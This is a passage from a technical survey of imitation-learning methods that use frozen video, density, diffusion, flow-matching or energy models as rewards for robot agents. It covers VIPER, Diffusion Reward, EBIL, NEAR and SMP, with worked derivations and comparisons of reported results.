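In the peg example, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of −5 in the absorbing state as well, dropping the peg and finishing the task are both worth −500. Adding a constant to every reward changes both values by the same amount, so any difference between them comes from what the discriminator has learned. If the operator finishes after 100 steps, 37 per cent of the discounted weight falls in the absorbing state, compared with 90 per cent if the arm drops the peg after 10 steps. The arm is in that state more often than the operator,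 so its log-ratio reward there is log(0.37/0.90), or about −0.9 per step. If the operator's episodes never ended, the absorbing state would lie outside the expert distribution, and the reward would strongly discourage the arm from entering it.

The correction removes the automatic bonus or penalty for episode length, but the absorbing state is the same after a success as after a failure. If the arm learned to drop the peg at step 100, it would spend as much time in that state as the operator. Only the steps before the ending could then distinguish the drop from a success, and the last of those steps are unlikely to resemble anything in the fifty recordings.

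## Log-likelihood as the reward

*Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji et al., 2023) introduced VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards), the best-known likelihood reward. A video model learns from recordings of an expert, and an agent earns more reward the better the model predicts the agent's camera images. The recordings don't need to include the expert's motor commands, so for the peg task, video of the operator's robot arm would be enough.

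### Scoring a video frame by frame

VIPER first uses an encoder to compress each frame into a grid of discrete codes. Each code comes from a learned codebook and describes one patch of the image. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared VIPER with its own method, encoding each 64-by-64-pixel frame as an 8-by-8 grid of codes.

An autoregressive transformer then learns to predict the codes in the expert's videos one at a time. For each position, it outputs a probability for every entry in the codebook, given the earlier codes in the same frame and the codes of the previous k frames. Training raises the probability of the codes that appear in the expert's videos.

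The encoder and the transformer stay unchanged while the agent learns, so this is a frozen reward. After each action, the encoder converts the new frame into codes z₁, z₂ and so on, and the transformer scores them in a single pass:

log p(xₜ₊₁ | last k frames) ≈ Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, codes of the last k frames)

rₜ = log p(xₜ₊₁ | last k frames) + β bₜ

Here bₜ is an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and β is its weight. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise the total.

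Suppose the arm is moving towards the hole. The transformer assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of the 48 codes that show the background, and 0.5 to each of the 16 codes around the arm, because the arm's exact position is harder to predict. The frame's log-likelihood is then −11.6. If the peg slips and four of those 16 codes fall to a probability of 0.001 each, the log-likelihood drops to −36.4. The reward therefore falls when the peg slips, even though no one has defined what a slip is. But if the arm has stood still for a few frames and all 64 codes have a probability of 0.99, the log-likelihood is −0.6, far higher than for the expert's movement.

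Adding up the frame scores over a run gives the log-probability of the whole video. If both distributions are over whole videos, the KL divergence splits in the same way as it did for occupancy measures:

−KL(agent's videos ‖ expert's videos) = E[Σₜ log p_expert(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)] + H(agent's videos)

Matching whole videos is stricter than matching the occupancy measure ρ. In Lazzati and Metelli's two-step coin example, the agent matches the expert's ρ, but half of its sequences never occur in the expert's data. A model that conditions on the previous frame would give those sequences a very low score.

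VIPER approximates both terms of this objective. It uses the probability of a frame's codes instead of the probability of the frame itself, and the last k frames instead of the full history. Two frames with the same codes get the same score, even if the peg is just inside the hole in one and just outside it in the other. The exploration bonus is a looser substitute for the entropy of the agent's videos. A common bonus, random network distillation (RND), trains one network to predict the output of a random, frozen one, as Noise-Guided Transport does, but it rewards the agent for a large prediction error, which is a sign of unfamiliar images. This error shrinks as the images become familiar, whereas the entropy term would keep rewarding varied behaviour throughout training.

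### VIPER's results

Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, 7 Atari games and 6 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the Control Suite tasks, simulated bodies balance, walk or run. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, DreamerV3 and DrQ. For comparison, they also trained agents on the tasks' own rewards and with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which retrains a discriminator to separate the agent's observations from the expert's.

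VIPER agents reached expert-level performance on a wide range of tasks across the three groups without receiving the task reward. The conditions were favourable for a video model because the expert videos came from the same simulators, so any difference between the agent's images and the training images was due to the agent's behaviour rather than new lighting or a new camera. However, images can contain more than behaviour. In an Atari frame, for instance, the model has to predict the digits on the scoreboard as well as the play.

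The cross-embodiment test went a little further from the training data. The video model learned from experts controlling two different robot arms, but some tasks appeared with only one of the arms. An agent controlling the other arm could still learn such a task from the video model's reward. This shows that the model can handle a new pairing of a familiar arm and a familiar task. It doesn't show whether the reward would work for an arm absent from the training data.

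### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

Escontrela and colleagues explain the need for the entropy term with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.6 and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The log-probabilities of two possible sequences are

all heads: 1,000 log 0.6 = −511

600 heads and 400 tails, in one particular order: 600 log 0.6 + 400 log 0.4 = −673

All heads is the most probable single sequence, about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any one sequence with 600 heads, but its probability is only about 10⁻²²², so it practically never occurs. Sequences with 600 heads are common because there are roughly 5 × 10²⁹⁰ of them. In about 95 per cent of attempts, the number of heads lies between 570 and 630.

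An agent that chooses which side to show and is rewarded only with the log-probability will show heads every time, just as the agent in the three-state example stayed in the first state. Adding the entropy term at full weight corrects this, but at a tenth of that weight the best agent still shows heads 98.3 per cent of the time.

In a video of the operator, slight hand movements and pauses of varying length correspond to the tails. Each particular pause or wobble is improbable, but a long recording without any would be very unusual. A reward based on likelihood alone gives an agent no incentive to reproduce this variety, and it may be higher for a predictable sequence that also leaves out the task.

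In some environments, the missing entropy is easy to compute. *IL-flOw* (2022) uses a normalising flow to model the expert's transitions from one state to the next, and rewards the agent with the log-probability of its own transitions plus an entropy term. If the environment is deterministic and each action leads to a different next state, all the randomness in the agent's path after the initial state comes from its choice of actions. With discrete actions, the usual action-entropy bonus at full weight then supplies the missing entropy. With continuous actions, the calculation must also include how much the dynamics stretch or shrink differences between actions.

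Unlike the state densities in the previous section, the flow predicts the next state given the current one, so an action bonus is enough here.

### Densities over states and actions

When the simulator provides positions and velocities, a method can model the expert's state-action pairs instead of video. In *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020) fitted a density to a single demonstration and trained an agent with the log-density as a frozen reward. They also tried to include the entropy of ρ_agent without training a second density model.

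Their solution is a lower bound on that entropy:

H(ρ_agent) ≥ H(s₀) + (1 + γ) H(π) + γ Σₜ γᵗ I(sₜ₊₁; sₜ)

H(s₀) is the entropy of the starting state, H(π) is the discounted entropy of the agent's actions, and I is an estimate of the mutual information between consecutive states, which measures how much knowing one state reduces uncertainty about the next. The H(π) term encourages varied actions. The I term encourages the agent to find places where its next state is predictable, and H(π) then pushes it to act more randomly there. Kim and colleagues turned both terms into rewards for each step. They estimated the mutual information with a fixed formula based on the distance between states, and tuned the weights instead of using those in the bound.

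Kim and colleagues tested two density models on five simulated robots, an autoregressive model called MADE and an energy-based model. They trained the energy-based model on the slope of the log-density to avoid computing the normalising constant. It reached roughly expert-level returns on all five robots. On the humanoid, for instance, it scored 5,305 against the expert's 5,417, while GAIL scored 204 and behavioural cloning 353. They argue that the unknown constant doesn't change the best policy. This holds in their mathematical setting, where episodes never end, but not necessarily on the standard humanoid task, where a fall ends the episode.

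MADE reached expert level on four of the robots but failed on Ant, a four-legged robot, where its return was 555, compared with 4,293 for the energy-based model. Although MADE computes densities exactly, Kim and colleagues found that the density it learned had false peaks and that the agent was settling on them.

They also varied the weight of the mutual-information reward. The table shows the results for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner. The last column is the KL divergence between the agent's and the expert's action choices in states the agent visited, divided by the corresponding figure for a random policy. Lower values mean closer imitation.

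| Weight | True return | Distance from the expert's actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 5,697 | 0.32 |
| 0.005 | 4,511 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 103 | 1.41 |

The expert's return was 4,142. With the smallest weight, the agent ran faster than the expert but imitated it less closely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agent concentrating on the expert's most common behaviour. For a runner, that behaviour is fast running, so leaving out the less common behaviour raises the return. With the largest weight, the agent varied its behaviour so much that it barely moved forward.

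Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023), in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*, fitted a normalising flow to one expert demonstration and used its log-density alone as the reward. Across five robots, with five random seeds each, the agents' average score was about zero, on a scale where the expert scores 1. Kim and colleagues had got a very different result, also from one demonstration and with the same family of reinforcement learning algorithms. But they used different density models and reported the agent from each run that scored highest on the learned reward, whereas Freund and colleagues reported performance at the end of training. Freund and colleagues could not run the earlier method because no code was available, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

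Adding a second flow for the agent's density didn't solve the problem. The difference between the two log-densities should estimate the log-ratio reward, but agents trained on it scored at most 0.16. Each flow was trained on only one of the two data sets, and its output had little meaning on the other. When an untrained agent reaches states far from the demonstration, the expert flow still assigns them a density, but normalising flows are known to be unreliable on such states.

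Coupled Flow Imitation Learning, their own method, trains the two flows together. It uses another way of writing the KL divergence, due to Donsker and Varadhan:

KL(ρ_agent ‖ ρ_expert) = max over h of { E_agent[h] − log E_expert[exp h] }

The maximum occurs when h equals log(ρ_agent/ρ_expert) plus any constant. Freund and colleagues set h to the difference between the two flows' log-densities and train both flows to maximise the expression, which evaluates each flow on both data sets. The reward is −h, squashed to between −6 and 6. With this change the average score rose to 1.012. Without the squashing, the score was −0.091. Replacing the flows with an ordinary neural network for h gave about 0.19.

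The method retrains both flows every 1,000 steps, so it lacks the main convenience of VIPER and of Kim and colleagues' method, a reward that stays fixed. But it learns from very little data. In one set of tests, Freund and colleagues kept only every hundredth step of the demonstration, which left ten state-action pairs, and agents could still often recover the expert's behaviour. The method also worked when given only the expert's states, without the actions.

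### Rewarding predictability instead of likelihood

Like VIPER, Huang and colleagues used a frozen video model, but they replaced the transformer with a diffusion model and changed the score. They had noticed that VIPER's reward fell sharply on expert videos outside the training set, even though the behaviour was just as good. They attributed part of the drop to the transformer, which predicted complicated scenes less accurately than a diffusion model. On videos of a real robot hand, the structural similarity between predicted and actual frames was 0.768 for the transformer and 0.856 for the diffusion model, where 1 means identical.

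The new score depends on how varied the model's predictions are. Huang and colleagues gave their diffusion model some recent frames and had it generate several possible next frames. After expert behaviour, the generated frames resembled one another closely, with a structural similarity of 0.941. When they mixed in random actions, the similarity fell, reaching 0.829 for entirely random behaviour. They therefore rewarded the agent for reaching situations in which the model's predictions vary little, using the negative conditional entropy:

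r_CE = −H(p(· | recent frames)) = E[log p(x′ | recent frames)]

The average is over frames x′ that the model generates. VIPER scores the frame the agent produced, but the entropy reward doesn't depend on that frame until it becomes part of the recent history. If the peg slips, VIPER's reward drops immediately, while the entropy reward changes only at the next step, and only if the slip makes the model less certain about what comes next.

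For the biased coin, the entropy reward is −0.673 at every toss, whichever side the agent shows. This removes the incentive to show heads every time, but gives no incentive to show heads 60 per cent of the time. The reward is also higher where the expert's next move is more predictable. If the operator goes left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, the point just before the choice has a reward of −0.69, while a stretch with only one way forward has a reward of zero. An agent can therefore gain reward by avoiding places where the expert had a choice, even if they are useful for the task.

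To compute the reward, the method gives the diffusion model the last two frames. Starting from random codes, the model generates a next frame in ten denoising steps, and the method calculates a bound on the log-probability of that frame. A single generated frame stands in for the whole average. Huang and colleagues then subtract the mean reward for expert videos and divide by its standard deviation, because the raw values differ greatly between tasks. The full reward is

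r = (1 − α) r_CE + α r_RND + r_task

where r_RND is the novelty bonus described above and r_task is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They set α to 0.95 on every task except one. The exception was a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, where they set it to zero because the novelty bonus could lead the hand to drop the pen. A dropped pen is new to the agent, but it isn't part of the variety in the expert's behaviour that the entropy term is meant to preserve.

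Huang and colleagues tested Diffusion Reward on seven gripper tasks, with 20 expert videos per task, and on three tasks for a many-jointed robot hand, with 50 per task. Its success rate was 38 per cent higher than that of the best competing method on the gripper tasks and 35 per cent higher on the hand tasks. VIPER did worse than the novelty bonus alone. Standardising VIPER's reward in the same way helped, which suggests that the reward's scale was part of the problem, but it still did worse than Diffusion Reward.

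Every method in this comparison also received the task's success signal. When Huang and colleagues removed that signal from Diffusion Reward, performance fell sharply, though it fell less on the door-opening task, where finding new states is much the same as completing the task. So the comparison shows that Diffusion Reward helps an agent succeed sooner when a success signal is already available. Escontrela and colleagues had attempted the harder problem of learning a task from video alone.

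On the two hardest tasks, Huang and colleagues tested a diffusion model and a transformer, each with entropy and likelihood rewards. The diffusion model did better than the transformer, and entropy did better than likelihood with either model. They attribute entropy's advantage partly to better rewards for behaviour outside the training data. Their other experiments suggest that noise in the reward may also help, by making the agent explore more. The method generates only one frame at random, so the same history can receive different rewards. When they removed this randomness, performance dropped to about the level of the diffusion model with a likelihood reward. Averaging four generated frames, which should estimate the entropy more accurately, also slowed learning partway through. These tests used only three random seeds.

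Later results for Diffusion Reward are uneven. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with GenReward, a newer method, and with the environment's own reward. On a standing task for a one-legged robot, Diffusion Reward scored 776 and the environment's reward scored 646. On a walking task the scores were 28 and 640, and on the robot-hand door task they were 0 and 60. Standing needs less movement than walking, so the first two results fit a reward that favours predictable futures, but two tasks are not enough to establish this. GenReward scored highest on all four tasks in the comparison, including 782 for walking and 90 for the door.

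### Larger video models

VIPER and Diffusion Reward train their video models on expert recordings of the same tasks or closely related ones. A large model trained on a broad collection of videos covers far more scenes, but few of them show an expert doing the task. Its likelihood reflects how typical a video is of that collection, and a video of a robot arm dropping a peg may be just as likely as one of an arm inserting it. Using such a model as a reward therefore requires specifying the task, for example through a written instruction or further training on demonstrations.

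Many newer methods use the model's ability to generate video. *LuciBot* (2025) uses a large video generation model to produce training rewards for robots handling rigid, soft and jointed objects. It describes large video generation models as unexplored for this purpose, though it acknowledges earlier work that used video models as rewards. It argues that a sequence of generated frames gives continuous guidance through a task, whereas text or code rewards give less detail. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes TeViR, which also gives control agents dense rewards based on imagined videos.

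With these methods, the quality of the reward depends on whether the robot can do what the generated video shows. If the video shows the peg passing through the rim, the robot cannot match it frame by frame, and getting as close as possible may not be a good way to insert the peg. A likelihood reward can also be wrong, but it scores the arm's actual movement.

*ViVa* (2026) uses a video-generative model to estimate value instead of reward. The model predicts the robot's future joint readings and the value of its current situation. In three tasks on real robots, the value estimates tracked progress and detected errors. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) still lists video likelihood and conditional entropy as sources of reward, alongside vision-language models, which can judge generated frames against a written instruction. According to the paper, vision-language models generalise better,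 but their hallucinations can mislead the agent.

It is unclear how much a larger video model would improve a likelihood or entropy reward. Huang and colleagues found that their reward could guide agents on gripper tasks absent from the training videos, and they proposed larger models and broader data as the next step. But those agents also received the success signal for the new tasks, so the result doesn't show that the video model alone could specify the tasks. ViVa likewise predicts that pretraining at scale will generalise strongly across tasks, but leaves this untested for lack of resources.

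## Denoising losses, flow-matching losses and energies as the reward

VIPER and the neural density models compute a log-likelihood for the agent's behavior. For a diffusion or flow-matching model, that calculation is too slow to repeat at each of the several million steps where a robot arm receives a reward. These models can still score a single motion with their training loss. We add noise to the motion, run the frozen network on it, and measure the error in the network's prediction. A small error suggests that the motion resembles the demonstrations, so the reward is the negative error or another decreasing function of it.

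### The denoising loss as a bound on the likelihood

A diffusion model with K noise levels turns a point x into

x_k = √ᾱ_k x + √(1 − ᾱ_k) ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ_k falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as k rises. The network ε_θ(x_k, k) predicts ε. The denoising loss at x is the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_k, k)‖² over noise draws and levels.

To connect this to the likelihood, consider how the model generates x. It starts from pure noise x_K and samples a slightly cleaner point at each step. The likelihood of x is an integral over all the noisy sequences that could have led to it. Jensen's inequality replaces this integral with an average over sequences made by adding noise to x:

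−log p(x) ≤ E[log q(x₁, …, x_K | x) − log p(x, x₁, …, x_K)]

Here q describes the noising process and p the model's generation process. Grouping the terms by step gives a sum of KL divergences, plus a remainder C(x). Each divergence compares the true distribution of x_{k−1}, given x_k and the clean point, with the model's guess from x_k alone. If both are Gaussian with the same variance σ_k², their divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ_k². The means differ only because one uses the true noise and the other the predicted noise, so

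−log p(x) ≤ Σ w_k E‖ε − ε_θ(x_k, k)‖² + C(x)

w_k = β_k² / (2σ_k² α_k (1 − ᾱ_k))

where α_k = ᾱ_k/ᾱ_{k−1} and β_k = 1 − α_k. When the steps are small, w_k is half the fall in the log signal-to-noise ratio, log(ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)), at that step.

The remainder covers the last, almost noiseless step and the small mismatch between x_K and pure noise. It nearly cancels when we compare two ordinary points, but it shifts every reward, which matters when episodes vary in length.

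Ordinary training drops the weights and treats all noise levels equally, so it minimises a reweighted bound (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026, *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*). In a common schedule, β_k rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, and the weight is about 0.09 at the tenth step but 0.01 at the last. Dropping the weights therefore reduces the relative importance of fine detail, which only the low noise levels preserve.

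Even with the right weights, the inequality gives only a lower bound on the likelihood under the model. A low weighted loss guarantees a high likelihood, but the likelihood may still be high when the loss is high. The bound applies to the loss averaged over the noise, so the guarantee no longer holds if the method uses only a few noise draws.

### The flow-matching distance

A flow-matching model allows the same kind of test with velocities. The flow-matching distance of a point x is

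d(x) = E‖v_θ((1 − t)x₀ + t x, t) − (x − x₀)‖²

where the average is over Gaussian noise points x₀ and times t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, a method estimates it from N draws:

d(x) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ‖v_θ((1 − tᵢ)x₀ᵢ + tᵢ x, tᵢ) − (x − x₀ᵢ)‖²

FM-IRL calls this score a distance and builds a retrained classifier from it, but the score isn't a metric. It takes one point instead of two, and it is positive even at the centre of the expert data. It stays positive because the paths between many pairs of noise and demonstration pass through the same intermediate point, where the network can at best output their average velocity.

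A Gaussian example shows how this score differs from a likelihood. Suppose the expert data have one coordinate with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the network has learned the exact velocity field. At an intermediate point z, the average velocity is

v(z, t) = z (t s² − (1 − t)) / D, with D = (1 − t)² + t² s²

Substituting z = (1 − t)x₀ + t x and subtracting from x − x₀ leaves an error of

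((1 − t)x − t s² x₀) / D

Since x₀ has mean zero and variance one, the expected squared error is ((1 − t)² x² + t² s⁴)/D². To average this over t, we can substitute r = t/(1 − t), which gives

d(x) = ∫₀^∞ (x² + s⁴ r²) / (1 + s² r²)² dr = (π/4)(x²/s + s)

For several independent coordinates, the distances add up:

d(x) = (π/4) Σᵢ (xᵢ²/sᵢ + sᵢ)

The negative log-likelihood is Σᵢ xᵢ²/(2sᵢ²) plus a constant. Both increase with the square of the displacement, but the negative log-likelihood penalises displacement in a narrow direction much more heavily.

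Suppose that just above the hole, the operator's recorded positions have a standard deviation of 1 cm along the approach and 1 mm sideways, so s = (1, 0.1) in centimetres. A position 2 cm along the approach, (2, 0), is two standard deviations from the centre, and a position 3 mm to the side, (0, 0.3), is three. The second position is therefore less likely, but the flow-matching distance ranks them in the opposite order.

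| Excess over the score at the centre | 2 cm along | 3 mm sideways |
|---|---:|---:|
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.00 | 4.50 |
| Flow-matching distance | 3.14 | 0.71 |
| Denoising loss, noise of 1 mm | 0.04 | 2.25 |
| Denoising loss, noise of 1 cm | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Energy of the noisy data, noise of 1 mm | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Energy of the noisy data, noise of 1 cm | 1.00 | 0.04 |

If a 3 mm offset makes the peg hit the rim, the flow-matching distance gives the arm the wrong signal because of how it weights the squared velocity error. Multiplying that error by t/(1 − t) before averaging makes the part that depends on x exactly x²/(2s²). This is the weighting of the denoising bound, rewritten for velocities. The part that doesn't depend on x then grows without limit as t approaches 1, so an implementation has to subtract it or stop just short of 1.

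The other rows come from adding noise of standard deviation σ to the data without shrinking them. The denoising loss at that noise level exceeds its value at the centre by σ²x²/(s² + σ²)² for each coordinate. This excess is greatest when σ equals s, so the loss at each noise level responds mainly to displacements in directions where the spread of the data is similar to σ. The energy of the noisy data rises by x²/(2(s² + σ²)). With 1 mm of noise, the energy ranks the two positions correctly and clearly penalises the 2 cm displacement, which barely changes the denoising loss.

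Rescaling both coordinates to a standard deviation of 1 would fix the ranking here, but if the coordinates were strongly correlated, the data would still be narrow in one direction. For example, two joint angles that each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.98 have a standard deviation of 1.41 along one diagonal and 0.14 along the other.

Like a likelihood, the flow-matching distance has no entropy term, so the arm does best by staying at the centre. Adding the full entropy of the arm's positions still wouldn't make the arm match the operator. The best distribution would then be proportional to exp(−d(x)), with standard deviations of 8 mm along the approach and 2.5 mm sideways, compared with the operator's 10 mm and 1 mm.

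The estimate is also noisy when it uses few draws. For a coordinate with s = 1, the estimate from one draw at the centre has a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 1.47. That noise would often hide the difference of 0.71 between the sideways position and the centre, and averaging 100 draws still leaves a typical error of 0.15. Reusing the same draws for every position usually makes comparisons steadier, but part of the error then stays fixed, and the agent can learn from it.

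### Energy-Based Imitation Learning

Frozen energy rewards predate most diffusion rewards. In *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, Liu, He and colleagues (2021) fitted an energy to the expert's state-action pairs, froze it, and used the negative energy as the agent's reward. They argue that adversarial methods alternate between training the reward and the policy because of the unknown constant Z. Training the reward by maximum likelihood requires estimating Z with samples from the model, and the agent's policy supplies those samples.

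Denoising score matching avoids Z. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an expert pair x to produce y. The best guess of x from y is then

y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y) = y − σ² ∇E(y)

where p_σ is the density of the noisy data. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the energy network to minimise

‖x − y + σ² ∇E(y)‖²

Z never appears because adding a constant to the energy doesn't change its slope. The result is the energy of the noisy data rather than the original data, as in the last two rows of the table.

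They justify the reward with the bound

KL(ρ_agent ‖ ρ_expert) ≤ E[E(s, a)] − H(π) + constant

where the average is over the agent's visits and H(π) is the entropy of its actions. The bound leaves out the entropy of the agent's states. That is valid when the states are discrete, because their entropy can't be negative, but continuous positions can have negative entropy. In either case, the pull towards the expert's most common states remains.

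On a one-dimensional track, the expert's average action was 0.25 up to position 5 and 0.75 after that. From 40 demonstrations, the energy network learned a reward that followed the expert density. The agent quickly learned the right average actions, but its actions varied less than the expert's. AIRL also learned a good policy, but its final reward looked almost like the inverse of the expert density. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an entropy term in AIRL's reward. That fits the log-ratio reward, which also depends on the agent's density.

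Results on simulated robots depended on the expert and on when the researchers measured performance. With four trajectories from a mediocre expert, the method outperformed all the other imitators on four of five robots at the end of training. On Walker2d, it scored 2,335, compared with 329 for GAIL and 2,637 for the expert. GAIL and AIRL sometimes did well during training but got worse before the end, so part of this lead comes from the stability of a frozen reward.

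Liu and colleagues then used strong experts and took each method's best checkpoint. On Walker2d, the energy reward reached 3,027, while the three adversarial methods scored between 3,987 and 4,226. It also fell behind on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but did far better on a lunar-landing game with fewer dimensions. Liu and colleagues suspect that their simple energy network didn't model high-dimensional data accurately enough.

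However, a more accurate energy was not always a better reward. The agents sometimes learned more efficiently with energies from partly trained networks than with energies from fully trained ones. Liu and colleagues explain that a well-fitted energy can give little useful reward where the expert rarely goes, while one from a partly trained network is smoother.

They also fitted an energy to 4,000 hand-made points along a path and trained an agent to follow the path. A density over positions doesn't indicate which way to travel, so the agent moved back and forth near the start until they added a reward for exploring along the horizontal axis.

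### NEAR: energies at several noise levels

*Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 noise levels to address flat rewards. The standard deviation of the noise falls from 20 to 0.01, by a constant factor from each level to the next. Wide noise spreads the expert data enough to cover the movements of an untrained policy, while narrow noise leaves the data almost unchanged. NEAR trains its energy network with denoising score matching on transitions from one state to the next, so it doesn't need the expert's actions. It flips the sign of the energy so that transitions closer to the expert's get higher values.

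The agent starts with the widest noise. NEAR then tracks

progress = (current mean energy) / (mean energy when this level began) − 1

The agent moves to the next narrower level if progress rises above a threshold α and returns to the previous level if progress falls below −α. Diwan and colleagues call this annealing. It is meant to keep the reward informative for the current policy while making the reward stricter as the policy improves.

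The way NEAR builds the energies limits what annealing can do. A single network e(x), with no noise level among its inputs, supplies all of them through the formula

e(x, σ) = e(x)/σ

Moving to the next level therefore multiplies every energy by about 1.17 and doesn't change how the energies rank any two motions, whereas changing the noise level in the table above can reverse a ranking. Switching levels in NEAR can still affect learning, because NEAR subtracts a recent average from the reward, divides by ten and applies tanh, which flattens large values.

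The progress rule also depends on an arbitrary constant, since training determines only the slope of the energy. A rise from 10 to 11 counts as 10 per cent progress, but if we add 90 to every energy, the same rise counts as 1 per cent. If the energies were negative, a rise would count as negative progress.

#### Comparison with Adversarial Motion Priors

Diwan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on motion-capture recordings and compared NEAR with AMP, which retrains a discriminator while the policy learns. They trained each method five times per task. Pose error is the average difference between the positions of the agent's and expert's body parts, after aligning the two motions in time. Spectral arc length measures smoothness, and values closer to the expert's are better.

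| Motion (number of clips) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Smoothness, NEAR | Smoothness, AMP | Smoothness, expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 m | 0.51 m | −7.52 | −8.78 | −5.40 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 m | 0.65 m | −7.24 | −9.71 | −3.79 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 m | 0.32 m | −6.87 | −9.93 | −1.73 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 m | 0.82 m | −6.60 | −8.10 | −12.28 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 m | 0.41 m | −4.72 | −13.84 | −4.71 |
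| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 m | 0.58 m | −5.59 | −3.16 | −3.39 |

NEAR matched the expert's smoothness better than AMP on four of the six motions, but had a lower pose error only on running. It did worst relative to AMP when it had a single clip. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to model the expert distribution, which is hard with so little data, whereas AMP only has to classify.

The mummy walk shows that smoothness alone can be misleading. NEAR's smoothness score was almost identical to the expert's, but its agents moved at an average of 0.33 metres per second, compared with 0.73 for the expert and 0.98 for AMP. NEAR's speed also varied widely between runs. On the left punch, its agents' bodies moved at 0.01 metres per second, compared with 0.16 for the expert. A reward for common, predictable states could produce this kind of result, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.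 The evaluation used only the 20 most rewarding trajectories from each run, so typical behaviour may have been worse for both methods.

With an added task reward for reaching a target, NEAR did better than AMP at the running version, with a return of 1.74 against −0.15, and slightly better at the walking version. AMP did slightly better when the humanoid also had to punch the target, but NEAR's results on that task varied widely.

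The evidence for annealing comes mainly from one motion, the crane pose. On walking and running, fixing σ at about 9.2 gave almost the same pose errors as annealing it. On the crane pose, annealing lowered the error from 1.38 to 0.94 metres. With an added reward for staying upright, the fixed σ gave a slightly lower error than annealing, 1.23 metres against 1.33.

Diwan and colleagues report that the return often fell when the noise level changed late in training. They suggest that some of the agent's motions fell outside the region where the narrower energy was reliable. The scaling may also be a reason, because dividing a negative energy by a smaller σ makes it more negative even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. They also found that policies could get stuck when the recordings contained the same transitions in both directions. For example, if the expert leans left and then right,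 the agent can rock between two states and look like the expert at every step.

NEAR was slower overall than AMP on most tasks because it had to train the energy first. Walking took about 25 minutes, compared with 18 for AMP. The reinforcement learning was faster, though, because there was no discriminator to retrain. To test the instability of adversarial rewards, Diwan and colleagues paused an AMP policy's training and retrained its discriminator. Within 75 training iterations, the discriminator could separate the agent from the expert perfectly, and the agent's reward fell to almost zero. They say it is unclear why adversarial methods still perform about as well as NEAR.

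### Reusable priors for motion

A frozen reward is more useful if several agents can share it. *SMP* (score-matching motion priors; Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a diffusion model on human motion, independently of any task, and used its denoising loss as a reward for natural movement. The agent receives a separate reward for its task, such as reaching a target. An adversarial prior usually needs retraining for each new policy, so developers have to keep the original recordings. With SMP, they can discard the recordings after training the diffusion model.

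SMP computes the reward by adding noise to a short sequence of the agent's motion and comparing that noise with the network's prediction. Mu and colleagues argue that this gives useful guidance even when the motion is unlike the recordings. The network may never have received a clean example of such a motion, but with enough noise added, the motion overlaps with noisy versions of the recordings. A large amount of noise also hides details, so the method has to balance guidance on unfamiliar motions against precision.

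SMP takes its loss from score distillation, which uses a diffusion model to adjust an image. Score distillation follows the slope of the noisy data's log-density and ignores how the network's prediction changes with the input. A reinforcement learning agent receives only the size of the denoising error, so it optimises a different objective. In the peg example with 1 mm of noise, the 2 cm displacement raises the energy that score distillation would follow by 1.98, but raises the denoising loss by only 0.04.

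Mu and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the weighting of noise levels makes little difference in score distillation. That may not hold for rewards, since changing the noise level reversed the ranking in the peg example. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SMP uses three of the diffusion model's noise levels, at steps 22, 15 and 8, and normalises the error at each. This prevents the level with the largest typical error from dominating the reward but doesn't restore the weights of the likelihood bound.

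Mu and colleagues trained one general model on motions in 100 styles. By prompting it, they could get a separate reward for each style without further training, and could also combine styles that never appeared together in the recordings. They report motion quality comparable to that of the best adversarial methods. However, the agent can still exploit errors in the frozen denoising loss, and reusing the model carries the same errors into every task.

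A reward for natural motion doesn't indicate which motion suits the situation. A humanoid may need to walk to a nearby target, run to a distant one, or turn round first if the target is behind it. Mo and colleagues address this by adding a small trainable network, called an adapter, to SMP's frozen model. The adapter receives the task context, such as the target's position, and corrects the predicted noise.

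To train the adapter, the method gives each recorded motion x a weight in context c:

w(c, x) = exp(α R(c, x)) / E[exp(α R(c, x′))]

Here R is a learned measure of how well the motion suits the context, α controls how strongly the weights favour the best matches, and the average is over the recordings. The method learns R partly from moments when the agent did better than expected. A second training term favours recorded motions over the agent's own, because an agent that is still learning may not have tried the best motions yet.

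Across five humanoid tasks, adding the adapter to either SMP or AMP improved final returns and reduced the practice needed. The gains in final returns were generally smaller with SMP. Because the adapter changes as the agent learns, the reward is only partly frozen. Training the adapter also requires the recordings that SMP could otherwise discard.

#### Scoring changes in pose

Gao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PFM-HR*, used a frozen flow-matching model in another way, to score the direction in which a humanoid's joints move. They trained it on up to 60 million individual poses in no particular order. The network takes a noisy pose and estimates the clean one. Its Jacobian, J, records how that estimate changes when the noisy pose changes slightly. For a perfect network,

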